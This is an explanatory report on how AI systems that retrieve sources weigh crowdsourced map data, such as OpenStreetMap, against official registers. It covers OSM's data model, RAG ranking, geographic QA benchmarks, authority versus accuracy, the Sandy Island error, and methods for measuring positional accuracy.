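# Grounding AI answers in crowdsourced and authoritative sources

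## Crowdsourced maps, official maps and AI answers built on retrieved sources

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. On its own, it answers questions from what it learned in training. Many AI systems now also search the web, a document collection or a database for relevant material, and the model writes its answer from the results. Researchers call this method retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It helps with facts too recent or too local for a model to have learned, but it also makes the answer depend on sources that vary widely in reliability. Volunteers wrote some of these sources, while mapping agencies, statistical offices and health ministries issued others. A search for a clinic's closing time, for example, can return both kinds of source, with different times.

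Maps are convenient for studying the problem. OpenStreetMap (OSM) is the largest map database that volunteers maintain. Anyone can edit it or check an entry by visiting the place it describes.

### Citizens as sensors

In *Citizens as Sensors* (2007), the geographer Michael Goodchild coined the term volunteered geographic information (VGI) for map data that members of the public create and share, mostly without professional review. He based the idea on sensor networks, such as fixed instruments placed across landscapes and the air-pollution monitors children had worn in asthma research. People could form another such network, with more than six billion members at the time, each able to observe and interpret their surroundings. His editorial *Citizens as Voluntary Sensors* (Goodchild, 2007) pointed out that satellite images don't show place names or what goes on inside a building. Residents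 know both, and drivers who ask them for directions routinely treat them as experts.

Goodchild described VGI as "asserted" information, meaning that contributors put it forward with no citation or other authority behind it. They can also copy errors without knowing it. Google Earth's imagery of the university campus in Santa Barbara was then about 20 metres out of place, and further east it was about 40 metres out in the opposite direction, so anyone who traced a building from it copied the offset too. Goodchild thought the new maps lacked a way to ensure quality, remove errors and build the kind of trust that national mapping agencies had long enjoyed.

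### How OpenStreetMap stores the world

OSM describes everything with three kinds of element, according to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Elements* page. A node is a point with a latitude and a longitude, such as a water well or a park bench. A way is an ordered list of up to 2,000 nodes that traces a line, such as a road or a river; if it ends where it began, it can outline a building or a wood. A relation groups elements and can give each a role. OSM uses relations to record bus routes and bans on turning from one street into another.

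OpenStreetMap describes map features with tags, each made up of a free-text key and a free-text value. The tag highway=residential, for example, marks a way as a street that gives access to homes. Mappers document tagging conventions and mostly follow them, but there is no fixed dictionary of tags, so the database accepts nonsense, which stays until a person notices it. One newcomer's edit produced a lake with wired internet access where smoking was allowed. Another mapper welcomed the newcomer in a public exchange and pointed out the error, which someone had already undone.

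OpenStreetMap (OSM) groups edits into changesets. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Changeset* page defines a changeset as a group of edits by a single user over a short period. Volunteers review changesets to look after the areas they care about. Every element has a version number, the time of its last edit, the account that made it and the changeset number. OSM also keeps the full editing history of each element, including deleted ones. Every café on the map therefore has a provenance, meaning a record of where the data came from, who changed it and when.

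An OpenStreetMap element can hold only one tag per key, so a place cannot carry both amenity=restaurant and amenity=bar, though mappers can sometimes list several values under one key. If two mappers disagree about such a value, the later edit stands and the earlier one survives only in the history, so the current map doesn't show that they disagreed. The OpenStreetMap Wiki warns that some extracts produced by other parties leave out the version, user and time fields. An AI system that uses one of these extracts has a place's current data but not its edit history.

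### Who draws the map

Almost 2.4 million people have contributed to OpenStreetMap, according to *New User Statistics in ohsomeNow*, a post by HeiGIT, a Heidelberg research institute that builds tools for analysing the map. Around 50,000 of them, roughly 2%, were active in a typical month of 2025.

Some OpenStreetMap contributors survey their own neighbourhood on foot with a GPS device. Others use aerial images to trace roads and roofs in places they have never visited. These images show a building's shape but seldom its name. Humanitarian volunteers map regions where aid agencies need data. *The evolution of humanitarian mapping within the OpenStreetMap community* (Herfort, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2021) reports that such efforts had added 60.5 million buildings and 4.5 million roads since 2008.

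Companies pay staff to edit as well. Tockner, Herfort and colleagues, in *Corporate mapping in OpenStreetMap*, found that 36 countries accounted for 88% of corporate mapping between 2016 and 2024, and that the volume had fallen since 2021 even as more companies joined in. The fall could be abrupt. Apple's teams made about 14 million edits in 2020 and 4 million in 2022, by the count that Herfort (2024), in *Shifting trends in global evolution of corporate mapping in OSM*, presented to the OSM community's annual conference. (Edit counts are a rough measure. Anderson (2021), in *A 2021 Update on Paid Editing in OpenStreetMap*, points out that one new rectangular building registers as five changes, four nodes and a way, while a winding road can register as more than fifty.)

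According to Herfort, independent volunteers concentrate in the most developed countries, companies in countries of high and medium development, and humanitarian mappers in the least developed. So when an AI answer cites OpenStreetMap, the data may come from a resident's weekly corrections or from a single round of remote tracing, depending on the town.

Bulk imports further blur the line between crowdsourced and official maps. In a bulk import, a contributor loads an existing dataset, often an official one, all at once, including any quirks in how it records features. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, notes that imports from land registries often split one building into many parts. Official data can also be published in OSM's format. Ordnance Survey, Britain's national mapping agency, does this with one of its routing products, as its *OpenStreetMap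 schema* page explains, so a record's format doesn't prove who made it. Users also can't always tell whether a person drew a given building. Tockner (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of AI Adoption on the Sustainability of OpenStreetMap*, attributes this to the lack of a consistent way to mark data that AI generated or helped to produce.

### What official bodies do differently

National mapping agencies follow written specifications and employ cartographers with documented qualifications. Official gazetteers (lists of place names) record a name, location and type for each place. Compilers choose the type from a controlled vocabulary, whereas an OSM mapper can enter anything. Changing an entry can take years. The United States set up its Board on Geographic Names in 1890 to standardise names across the federal government, and Goodchild writes that renaming a feature requires a lengthy review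 and rarely succeeds. Public bodies apply the same discipline to the other official registers their mandates require, such as lists of addresses, schools or licensed clinics.

An authoritative source is one issued by a body with a recognised mandate and procedure for the subject. That status alone does not establish how accurate the source is, and following the procedure costs money. Goodchild, drawing on earlier work by Estes and Mooneyhan, called it a myth that governments keep the world well mapped, noting that state topographic mapping in most countries peaked in the mid-twentieth century and then declined. By 2007 the US Geological Survey had stopped trying to update its maps regularly.

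Official maps, like volunteer maps, contain a good deal of information from local people. Agency staff have long interviewed residents to verify place names, and national mappers in the United States draw on local governments, which number around 100,000. For official maps, however, someone following a procedure decided whether to accept the information.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

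Suppose a user asks which pharmacy near the bus station opens on Sundays. A typical RAG system handles the question in six steps.

1. The software turns the question into a query, sometimes rewording it or splitting it into parts.
2. It retrieves candidates from its store of documents or records. A common technique uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
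3. It ranks the candidates by a score and keeps the best few.
4. It pastes those few into a prompt, the text that goes into the language model, next to the user's question.
5. The model writes an answer.
6. The system attaches citations that link parts of the answer to the retrieved material.

The ranking in step 3 decides what the model gets to work with. A usual score is the cosine of the angle between the embedding q of the question and the embedding d of a candidate:

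s(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The score s is close to 1 when the two texts are about the same thing, whether or not the candidate is true. Source reliability is separate from s. It is the probability that a source is right about a given kind of fact in a given place, and a system that ranks by s alone in effect treats every candidate's source as equally reliable. Web search engines add other signals, such as links from other sites, but these reflect popularity at least as much as accuracy.

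Saeedan, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *GS-QA*, built a system of this kind to test language models on 2,800 geographic questions about the United States. They turned the name, type and address of each OSM record into an embedding, added a small set of Wikipedia pages, and gave the model the ten records most similar to the question. Their database has columns for a feature's geometry, name, address and category, but none for its version or the date of its last edit. Two records of one pharmacy with the same name and address would get identical similarity scores, even if a mapper checked one last month and nobody has touched the other since 2011.

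The team addressed reliability earlier, when choosing what to ask about. Because volunteers write OSM, the team used only prominent records. A point of interest needed a name and at least part of an address, and a region needed a Wikipedia page for a question to start from it. This is sensible for a benchmark that needs dependable answers, but it also removes the thinly documented places where an AI system is most likely to go wrong.

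Retrieving sources by similarity of wording has a further weakness with maps. Perez observes that relevance to a place depends on distance and on whether one can get there. A pharmacy may match the question word for word yet be on the far side of a railway line that people cannot cross.

### Asking a database instead

The other approach is to have a database compute the answer. In the text-to-SQL version, which Saeedan and colleagues also tested, the model receives the question and a description of the tables, then writes a query in SQL, the standard database language. The database runs the query, and the model puts the result into words. In a variant, the model chooses among ready-made tools, such as "find the k nearest places of this type".

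Access to map data can make a model's answers far more accurate. *LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna, a lightweight OpenAI model, on 70 street-level questions about West Lafayette, a small city in Indiana. The model had to find, for example, the coordinates of a gym, the five supermarkets nearest a school, or every car repair shop within 200 metres of a pub. It scored 3.1% from memory and 99.3% with twelve tools that queried an OpenStreetMap (OSM) database.

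The answer key, however, came from the same copy of OSM that the tools queried. If one of those supermarkets has since closed, a system that names it still gets full marks. The 99.3% therefore measures faithfulness, the agreement of an answer with the supplied sources, and leaves open how well the answer agrees with West Lafayette. This is no fault in the experiment, whose purpose was to find out whether models can carry out spatial operations. To learn whether the map itself is right, researchers need reference data: a separate dataset or a field survey that they compare the map with and take as correct for the comparison. (It may have errors of its own, or simply be older than the map.)

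A structured query returns the records that meet its conditions, whatever their age, without scoring them for similarity or reliability. If no mapper has recorded a pharmacy, the query returns nothing, and a model may report that there is no pharmacy. Text retrieval, by contrast, always returns the ten nearest matches, even when none of them is useful.

### Why maps are a good test

Surveyors can check most facts on a map by visiting the place, for example to see whether a pharmacy is on a given corner. Most claims in an encyclopedia or a news archive can't be checked this way. A survey can't establish the right name for a disputed territory, though. When surveyors find an error in OSM, its public histories let researchers see how the error arose and how long it lasted.

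The most useful property of OpenStreetMap (OSM) for research is that its quality varies so much from place to place. *A harmonised, high-coverage, open dataset of solar photovoltaic installations in the UK*, a paper that draws on OSM, notes that the map can equal or beat commercial data in some parts of the world, depending on how much effort local mappers put in. Because the brand, software and editing rules are the same everywhere, researchers can study how the number of people watching the map affects its quality. The variation also means that no single quality rating for OSM can be right everywhere.

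Crowdsourced sources are of most concern in sparse regions, where few people contribute to them or check them. Models may also need the most help there. In a small preliminary probe of two models without tools, Choudhary and colleagues found that location errors were generally larger in West Lafayette and Indianapolis than in Chicago and New York. The evidence is thin, with only ten questions per task in each city, but it fits the idea that models learn little about places that few people write about. If those places also have few volunteers, lookups will be least dependable in areas that models know little about.

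Wikipedia and internet forums are the text counterparts of OSM, and AI systems retrieve from both. Wikipedia is more like the map because anyone can edit it and readers can inspect every earlier version of an article. But Wikipedia contributors are supposed to cite published works, while mappers can report what is on the ground, and an article can explain that sources disagree. On a forum, people reply to a post instead of overwriting it, so disagreement stays visible. A search may, however, retrieve a confident wrong post without the reply that corrected it.

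### Weighting, reconciling, disclosing

In the clinic example, an OSM record that nobody has edited for four years gives the closing time as six o'clock. The health ministry's register gives five o'clock, as the clinic reported when it last renewed its licence. A forum post from the spring mentions a locked door at half past four. A system that retrieves all three has to decide how much weight to give each. The weights may differ for opening hours and for the clinic's location, or between a capital city and a district with two active mappers.

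The system has to reconcile the records because they may describe different clinics. Names and coordinates differ between sources, and one building can house two practices. If the records describe the same clinic, the system must choose a closing time, combine the evidence, or decline to give a definite answer.

A link to OpenStreetMap shows the user where "six o'clock" came from, but not that the entry is four years old or that the ministry's register lists a different time. A patient deciding whether to set out at half past five would want to know both.

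## What makes a source authoritative, and when that predicts accuracy

Most people would call the health ministry's register the authoritative source for a clinic's closing time, but they could mean any of four things. The ministry may have a legal mandate to keep the register. It may follow a documented procedure for adding and changing entries. It may be accountable for errors, so that someone has to correct a wrong entry or answer for it in court. Or researchers may have measured the register's accuracy by checking it against the clinics themselves. Only the measurement shows directly how often the entries are right. The other three are reasons to expect accuracy, but a register can have any of them and still be inaccurate.

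EuroGeographics' *New report identifies key components of authoritative geospatial data* (2020) describes research into what people at Europe's national mapping agencies and land registries think makes their data authoritative. The seven recurring themes were agreed rules, a legal aspect, accountability, quality management, certification, traceability and maintenance, and accuracy was not among them. The resulting definition requires "known quality", which need not be high quality. A map that is right only to within 50 metres has known quality if its makers have measured the error and published it. EuroGeographics represents these agencies, and co-author Joep Crompvoets acknowledged that the label "authoritative" leads users to give the data more credit and helps to secure government investment.

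Health facility lists in sub-Saharan Africa show that a source can have an official mandate and still be inaccurate. Kenya's government has a master list of facilities and a second list in DHIS2, the software through which facilities file their monthly reports. The two should in theory be identical, but *Putting health facilities on the map* (Macharia, Beňová and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit that found a 17% discrepancy between them. Both lists are official, and wherever they contradict each other at least one is wrong. In Nigeria, six government departments and agencies worked with various development organisations to produce ten separate lists between 2010 and 2016, so someone told to use the official list would not know which one to choose.

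A source can also follow a careful procedure without a mandate. A research programme in Nairobi, not a government, produced the most widely used inventory of the region's public clinics. Macharia and colleagues want governments to lead this work. They accept that an unofficial list isn't necessarily worse, but they think it is more likely to be incomplete or imprecise.

An institution may stand behind one version of a document but not another. In *The Definitive Map and Statement*, Stoke-on-Trent City Council offers the public an online map of footpaths but warns that it is a working copy, for guidance only, and that nobody should rely on it for legal purposes. The council keeps a separate map that has legal force. A search engine or AI system will normally find the working copy.

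### The argument for preferring the official source

The simplest rule for a retrieval system is to prefer the official source whenever sources conflict. Many users would probably want this, and language models already lean towards government sources. As an argument about accuracy, the rule depends on four premises:

1. The official source is more accurate on average.
2. It is current.
3. It covers the question that the user asked.
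4. It is independent of its rival, meaning that neither took the disputed entry from the other or from a common origin.

### Accuracy on average

Suppose a ministry's list is right 90% of the time about whether a clinic is operating, OSM is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. (These figures are invented.) On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The probability that it is the ministry is

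(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

So a clearly better source is still wrong in about three out of ten disagreements. If the ministry's reliability falls to 70% in a remote district and OSM's stays at 80%, the ministry is right in only 37% of disagreements there. A rule based on a national average can therefore work for the country as a whole but favor the less reliable source in a particular district.

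A single list can also be more reliable for some kinds of fact than for others. Maina, Ouma and colleagues (2019), in *A spatial database of health facilities managed by the public health sector*, spent years assembling the Nairobi inventory, which covers 98,745 facilities in 50 countries and islands. They went to health ministries first and drew on 93 sources in all. Only 48% of the facilities came with coordinates, and some of those put a clinic in the wrong district, in a lake or outside the country. The team digitised another 11% from maps and located the remaining 41% by other means, such as matching a clinic's name to a nearby school or village. Every country's data contained duplicate entries. These lists may still be good evidence that a clinic exists, but many gave poor evidence of its location or none at all.

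Official lists do well at recording which health facilities exist. South, Dicko and colleagues (2021), in *A reproducible picture of open access health facility data in Africa*, looked for official lists that anyone could download and analyse, and found them in 7 of 52 countries. In all seven, the ministry's list had more locations than either the Nairobi inventory or healthsites.io, a volunteer project that builds its health data with OSM. They warn that the number of locations is a poor measure of quality, since a long list may include closed clinics and duplicates. The comparison is still some evidence that ministries know of public clinics that volunteers have not mapped.

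Official sources are also hard to tamper with, an advantage that average accuracy doesn't capture. In Stoke-on-Trent, a path comes off the definitive map only through a legal order, and an applicant needs strong evidence. A landowner who dislikes walkers can delete the same path from OSM in an evening. Other mappers may restore it the next day, or not for years if few people are watching. This is a reason to give official records extra weight in regions with few mappers, at least for facts that somebody has a motive to falsify, which seldom include a clinic's closing time.

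### Currency

The procedure that keeps vandals out also slows corrections. The Nairobi team collected most of its data between 2012 and 2018. Six years after publication, nobody had updated the inventory, although researchers still used it widely. Macharia and colleagues describe how quickly private clinics change in cities. Within a month, the authorities might close a clinic, another with the same name might open two streets away, and a pharmacy might move into the old building.

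Many national facility lists do not record when each entry changed, so a reader cannot allow for an entry's age. OpenStreetMap does record this, which makes its entries easier to audit.

A census is a stronger reason to trust an official source. In 2023 Kenya's health ministry led a count of all 14,883 health facilities in the country, public and private, and openly published their coordinates, services and capacities. The records in such a count all date from about the same time, whereas OpenStreetMap's entries for one town can be years apart. It is probably sensible to prefer the ministry's data in Kenya for a year or two after the count, but the case for doing so then weakens unless the ministry keeps the list up to date.

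### Coverage

Maina and colleagues left out private for-profit clinics, except in Botswana, because ministries' records of them were so patchy. They also left out clinics for soldiers, prisoners and students, and most specialist services. These exclusions suit a study of public health care, but someone with a feverish child may only want the nearest open clinic. In nine countries, including Nigeria, Kenya and Uganda, more than 30% of those who sought care for a child's fever went to the private sector, according to national surveys that Macharia and colleagues cite.

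Volunteers map private clinics too. South and colleagues found that healthsites.io tended to have more facilities than the Nairobi inventory in large cities such as Kigali, although the inventory had more in most countries overall. They attributed this partly to the types of facility each source includes. *A consolidated and geolocated facility list in Senegal from triangulating secondary data* reports that private clinics probably remained under-represented in its merged list too, and that most of the private addresses were too vague to place on a map.

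If OSM shows a private clinic that is missing from the ministry's list, the two sources may still be consistent, because the list may never have been meant to include private clinics. In that case, a system that treats the omission as an official denial would wrongly reject the OSM entry.

Official lists, however, classify facilities more reliably. *Mapping physical access to healthcare for older adults in sub-Saharan Africa* counted 24,571 hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices in OSM for the region, of which mappers had tagged 13,392 as hospitals. The Nairobi inventory has four times as many facilities but maps only 4,930 hospitals. Private hospitals explain some of the difference, and loose tagging probably explains much of the rest, since any mapper can tag a two-room clinic as a hospital. For a patient who needs surgery, the ministry's category is more useful than the volunteer's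 tag. This advantage holds only within a country, because the inventory kept each ministry's own terms, 172 in all, and a health centre in Kenya may offer different services from one in Sierra Leone.

### Independence, and the case of Sandy Island

In October 2012 the Australian research ship *Southern Surveyor* passed close to the supposed position of Sandy Island, in the Coral Sea between Australia and New Caledonia. Google Earth showed the island as a black shape 25 kilometres long and 5 kilometres wide. The ship's navigational charts showed no island, and the crew saw only open sea. The water was at least about 1,300 metres deep all along the ship's track, 5 kilometres south of the supposed island.

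Seton (2013), in *Obituary*, traces the error to the whaling ship *Velocity*, which reported an island there in 1876. A British Admiralty chart of 1908 included it. After later ships failed to find it, chart-makers marked it ED, for "existence doubtful". The French hydrographic service removed the island from its charts in 1974, and its Australian counterpart did the same in 1985. The official navigational charts of the two nearest countries had therefore been right about this for decades before the voyage.

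Sandy Island remained in another official product, the World Vector Shoreline, a digital coastline that a US government mapping agency had made from paper charts. The file was free and easy to use, so it became the standard coastline for scientists. GEBCO's *“Disappearance” of Sandy Island* (2012), a statement from an international project that maps the seafloor, reports that a global elevation model apparently took its coastline from this file, and that GEBCO took its land heights from that model. As a result, GEBCO's map showed land one metre above sea level where there was deep ocean. Maps of sea temperature had a gap in the same place because their makers had used the coastline to mask out land before processing the satellite data.

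When the news broke, some scientists argued on mailing lists that the island had to be real because it appeared in so many datasets. But the elevation models, the temperature maps and Google Earth all traced back to a single sighting from a whaler, possibly of a raft of floating volcanic rock. An AI system that retrieved all of these and chose the majority answer would have made the same mistake of counting copies as independent evidence.

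Official sources disagreed, so preferring the official source would not have helped. The difference between them was accountability. Ships' masters depend on navigational charts, and hydrographic services tell one another about corrections. No comparable process carried the correction into the coastline file. One case can't establish a general rule, but it suggests asking who would be harmed by an error in an official product and whether they could get it fixed.

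Health facility data have the same problem of shared origins. Maina and colleagues used place-name lists and online maps, including OSM, to locate clinics that had no coordinates. South and colleagues report that some of the inventory's coordinates came from healthsites.io, and that data from the inventory later went back into healthsites.io. If the inventory and OSM put a clinic at the same spot, both positions may come from one volunteer's guess. If they differ, the inventory may hold an older copy of a position that a mapper has since corrected in OSM, and preferring the inventory would restore the error. Volunteered sources also copy from official ones, as when OSM imported the US Census Bureau's TIGER road data.

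Traceability, one of the seven themes in the EuroGeographics research, is the best defence against treating dependent sources as independent. The Nairobi inventory has a field for the source of each coordinate. GEBCO publishes a companion grid that shows which depths come from ships' soundings and which from interpolation. A retrieval system can check whether two sources are independent only if it keeps such fields.

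### Facts that depend on an official decision

The official sources discussed so far describe facts that exist independently of them, but other facts depend on an official decision. In England and Wales, local authorities keep a definitive map and written statement of public paths. Under section 56 of the Wildlife and Countryside Act 1981, a footpath's appearance on the map is conclusive evidence that a public right of way existed there at the map's relevant date. A mapper who surveys the route may find a locked gate, which is useful to know about, but the gate doesn't affect the public's right to walk there.

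Even the definitive map's authority has limits. Caerphilly County Borough Council's *Landowner protection* explains that the map shows what is a right of way but not what isn't, so people can still apply to add missing paths. Authorities must also keep the map under review and correct mistakes. The law treats the map as binding for now but possibly wrong, which is a sensible way to treat any record people have to act on. Official status also doesn't help when the record contradicts itself. Birketts' *Definitive maps and statements*, a law firm's note, discusses a 2025 court case about a bridleway in Hertfordshire where the map conflicted with its own written statement.

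The official land register has only limited authority on where property boundaries run. *Part 6 Registration*, in the Land Registration Act 2002, provides that a registered boundary is normally a "general boundary", which does not determine the exact line. The official notes to the *Land Registration Act 2002* (2002) give the example of a plan that shows a boundary following a physical feature but not which side of the feature it runs on. According to HM Land Registry's *Land Registry plans*, the great majority of registered titles have general boundaries, and a court may look at physical features on the ground when the plan in a deed is unclear. An AI system that used the official plan to place a boundary to the nearest half metre would be claiming more precision than the registry does.

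### Disputed names and borders

Britain administers the Falkland Islands, and Argentina claims them as the Islas Malvinas. Each government has a mapping agency with a mandate, a procedure and qualified staff, so preferring the official source gives two answers about whose islands they are. Better surveying wouldn't settle the matter, because the dispute is over sovereignty rather than the coastline.

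Several narrower questions have answers. Britain runs the islands, and Argentina claims them. Each government's documents are the best evidence of that government's position, but they are not evidence that the other side is wrong. In such places, OSM's mappers draw borders according to who controls the ground and put names in different languages in separate tags. That is a reasonable convention for a map that people check by visiting, but it doesn't settle who rightfully owns the islands.

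A government can also change its official name for a place quickly. In January 2025 the US president ordered the Interior Department to rename the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America within 30 days. The order determined the name on US federal maps, but it didn't apply to Mexico, which also borders the gulf, or change what most people elsewhere called it. An answer that calls either name "the official name" leaves out whose official name it is.

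### When mandate settles a question

These cases suggest asking whether the official body could change the true answer by its own decision, with nothing else in the world changing. If it could, its decision settles the question. Otherwise, its record is evidence, and a system should weigh it by its accuracy, age, coverage and origin, like any other evidence.

| Question | Could the body change the answer by decision alone? | Role of the official record |
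|---|---|---|
| Does the clinic have a licence? | Yes | Settles it |
| Does the clinic close at five? | Usually not | Evidence |
| Is this path a public right of way? | Yes, by legal order | Settles it if the path is on the definitive map; a missing path remains open |
| Is the path passable in winter? | No | Weak evidence |
| On which side of the hedge does the boundary run? | Usually not | Evidence, unless the register shows an exact line |
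| What do US federal maps call the gulf? | Yes | Settles it for federal maps only |
| Is there an island at this position? | No | Evidence |

An official body can make a claim true only within its jurisdiction, and only through the document or decision that carries legal effect. For example, a clinic becomes licensed when the ministry grants it a licence. If a clerk mistypes the entry, or a website copies last year's register, the clinic keeps its licence and the copy is wrong. A retrieval system nearly always works from copies, so it should check their date and origin, even on questions the ministry has the power to settle.

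The test can also give different results for different fields in the same record. In the clinic example, the ministry decides whether the clinic may treat patients, and forum posts can't change that, no matter how many there are. But the closing time in the same row of the register is only what the clinic reported, so the forum post about the locked door may be the better source for it.

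## How accurately crowdsourced maps place and describe things

Researchers have tested the coordinates in crowdsourced maps far more often than the names, types and opening hours of places, and accurate coordinates are weak evidence that those details are correct.

### Four kinds of accuracy

ISO 19157 is the international standard on the quality of map data. The final draft of its current edition, ISO's *Geographic information — Data quality* (2022), defines accuracy as the closeness of a measurement to the true value. A note allows the "true value" to be a reference value accepted as true. A study can therefore report a map's accuracy in this sense even if the accepted reference data are wrong.

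Ariza-López, García-Balboa and colleagues (2021), in *Guide for the Positional Accuracy Assessment of Geospatial Data*, set out the standard's categories. Apart from completeness, which concerns missing and surplus objects, there are four:

- **Positional accuracy** is the closeness of recorded coordinates to true or accepted ones. It can be absolute (is the clinic at the right place on the Earth?) or relative (is it the right distance from the pharmacy next door?).
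- **Attribute accuracy**, which the standard calls thematic accuracy, is the correctness of names, classes and other descriptions.
- **Temporal quality** covers the accuracy and consistency of dates, and whether the data are valid for the time in question.
- **Logical consistency** is compliance with the rules of the data model. If two streets cross on the map but share no node, for example, route-finding software can't turn from one into the other.

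Maps that volunteers trace from images can have good relative accuracy but poor absolute accuracy. If the image is out of place, as in Santa Barbara, the buildings traced from it still keep their positions relative to one another. Someone who uses only that map may never notice the error, but it appears when a system combines the map with GPS coordinates or a dataset from another source.

It is hard to judge how current a detail in OSM is because the date of the last edit applies to the whole element. When a mapper corrects a clinic's phone number, the whole record gets a new date, even though nobody may have checked the opening hours for years.

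### Measuring errors in points

To test positions, an assessor picks well-defined points, such as building corners or road junctions, and finds the same points in the reference data. The distance between the two positions is the error at that point. The usual summary is the root mean square error (RMSE). MN GAC's *Positional Accuracy Measuring Reporting Standard*, a document for Minnesota's public bodies, describes it as the square root of the average squared difference from a more accurate, independent source. For n points with map coordinates (x, y) and reference coordinates (X, Y), the horizontal error is

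RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ [(x − X)² + (y − Y)²] )

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) gives large errors extra weight because it squares each error before averaging. Suppose a map places five clinics 3, 4, 5, 4 and 14 metres from their true positions. The average error is 6 metres, and the RMSE is about 7.2 metres. If all five were exactly 6 metres out, both would be 6 metres.

Neither figure shows whether the errors point in the same direction. If every clinic is 6 metres too far east, moving them all 6 metres west fixes the map, but no single correction helps if the directions are random. Assessors also average the signed east-west and north-south errors, because an average well away from zero reveals a systematic shift.

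Small samples make these estimates rough. The main American standard sets a minimum of 20 points. According to Ariza-López and colleagues, its result varies by about 11% either way with 20 points, and reducing that to 5% takes more than 100. Quality also differs between parts of OSM, and in such cases they advise testing each part separately.

### Measuring errors in lines

A winding road has few well-defined points, so researchers often use a buffer instead. Heidelberg University's *Exercise 03*, a course page that teaches the method, credits it to Goodchild and Hunter (1997). The assessor draws a band of width b on each side of the reference line and calculates

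share within b = length of the tested line inside the band / total length of the tested line

The buffer width, b, can decide which map looks better, so a percentage means very little without it. Suppose map A draws a whole road 9 metres from its true position, while map B draws nine tenths of the road 1 metre off and the rest 30 metres off. With a 10-metre buffer, A scores 100% and B scores 90%, but with a 5-metre buffer A drops to zero and B stays at 90%.

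The direction of the comparison also matters. *REST* (2026), a study of walking routes for people who need places to sit, compared OSM with official data for the German city of Mannheim, using a tolerance of 10 metres. It found that 97.6% of the official street length lay near a line in OSM, while 81.3% of the comparable OSM length lay near a line in the official data. Inspection showed that OSM had extra small footpaths, especially in residential areas, whereas paths are selected for the official map by topographic importance, so the unmatched OSM length is not necessarily in the wrong place.

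The method also doesn't check whether two lines represent the same feature. A service road 8 metres from a main road falls inside the main road's 10-metre band, even if the map leaves out the main road. Researchers can reduce the problem by matching names or road numbers first, but the result then depends on those attributes too.

### Haklay's comparison with Ordnance Survey

*How Good is Volunteered Geographical Information?* (Haklay, 2010) was the first systematic analysis of the quality of volunteered maps. It compared OSM with Ordnance Survey data for London and England. OSM had started in London in August 2004, so volunteers had had the most time to work there. On average, OSM positions were within about 6 metres of Ordnance Survey's.

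Individual points can be much further off than that average. If the errors were normally distributed, with the same spread east-west as north-south and no systematic shift, an average error of 6 metres would mean that about one point in twenty was off by nearly 12 metres or more.

Haklay also reported an overlap of about 80% for motorways only, using the buffer method on OSM data from March 2008. According to Heidelberg University, the test used a 20-metre buffer around the motorways in Meridian, an Ordnance Survey dataset, and a 1-metre buffer around those in OSM. On average, then, about 80% of OSM's version of a motorway fell inside a fairly wide band. This result is separate from the 6-metre figure and doesn't mean that 80% of OSM is correct.

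Meridian was a coarse reference. Ordnance Survey simplified its lines and intended it for scales no larger than 1:50,000, and it showed one whole square in Mayfair as a point. Ariza-López and colleagues put the smallest distance the eye can distinguish on paper at a quarter of a millimetre, which is 12.5 metres on the ground at 1:50,000. Some of the missing 20% may therefore be due to error in Meridian.

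### France, Ireland and Iraq

*Quality Assessment of the French OpenStreetMap Dataset* (Girres and Touya, 2010) extended the work to France and to more kinds of quality. For roads, Girres and Touya used both the average distance between two lines and the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point on either line to the nearest point on the other. If a mapper follows a road closely for five kilometres but cuts off one bend by 60 metres, the average distance is small but the Hausdorff distance is about 60 metres. The Hausdorff distance would matter more to a driver looking for a house on that bend. Girres and Touya concluded that better quality would require balancing contributors' freedom with respect for common specifications.

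In 2010, Cipeluch, Jacob and colleagues, in *Comparison of the accuracy of OpenStreetMap for Ireland*, compared OSM with Google Maps and Bing Maps in the centres of five Irish towns and cities. They counted serious errors, such as a wrong street name, road class or position, and judged them by local knowledge and checks on the ground. For regional roads, a middle tier of the Irish network, they found:

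| Place | Bing | Google | OSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ennis | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Drogheda | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Maynooth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Waterford | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Dublin | 8 | 4 | 5 |

OSM was the worst of the three in Ennis and the best in Drogheda. The counts are too small to support a ranking, and they combine different kinds of error. OSM's three errors in Ennis were all missing road names, while some of those in Dublin were missing roads. The researchers mapped Maynooth for OSM themselves, often updating it every fortnight, which probably improved OSM's score there.

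Even a commercial map could have very local errors. Google had drawn the streets of one Maynooth housing estate about 10 metres too far north, while the estates next to it were in the right place. Cipeluch and colleagues suspected the cause was automated tracing from a blurry aerial image. Google also put one hotel on the university campus, about 2 kilometres from its real site, and showed another in seven different places.

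These studies mostly compared one map with another, so a disagreement could come from an error in either map. Al-Bakri (2012) tested both OSM and official maps against field surveys in a Newcastle University doctoral thesis, *Developing Tools and Models for Evaluating Geospatial Data Integration*. The test areas included Cramlington and Clara Vale in northern England and Baghdad in Iraq. The official data were very close to the surveys in both countries, but OSM differed enough that Al-Bakri expected difficulties in combining its shapes with either the surveys or the official maps.

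The thesis covers only a few places early in OSM's growth, though. Al-Bakri also ran a factorial experiment, varying data source, feature type and number of data collectors together to separate their effects. Data source had the largest effect on OSM's geometric quality, and the factors interacted. A system can therefore judge a position better if it has information on how mappers obtained it than if it has only the fact that it came from OSM.

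### When the reference data are wrong

A comparison with reference data measures the errors of both datasets together. If the errors are independent and neither dataset has a systematic shift, they combine as

(measured RMSE)² = (map RMSE)² + (reference RMSE)²

This is the reason for a common rule that the reference should be at least three times as accurate as the map. If it is exactly three times as accurate, the measured error is about 5% larger than the map's true error (√(1 + 1/9) ≈ 1.05). If the reference is only as accurate as the map, the researcher attributes 41% too much error to the map.

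Copying has the opposite effect, because if a mapper traces a road from the reference, both datasets contain the same error and the comparison doesn't show it. Ordnance Survey released a large set of open data in April 2010, which OSM's mappers could trace. Heidelberg University has students repeat Haklay's motorway test with a newer Ordnance Survey product. A score above 80% could mean that volunteers now map better, but a finer reference or copying from Ordnance Survey would also raise the score.

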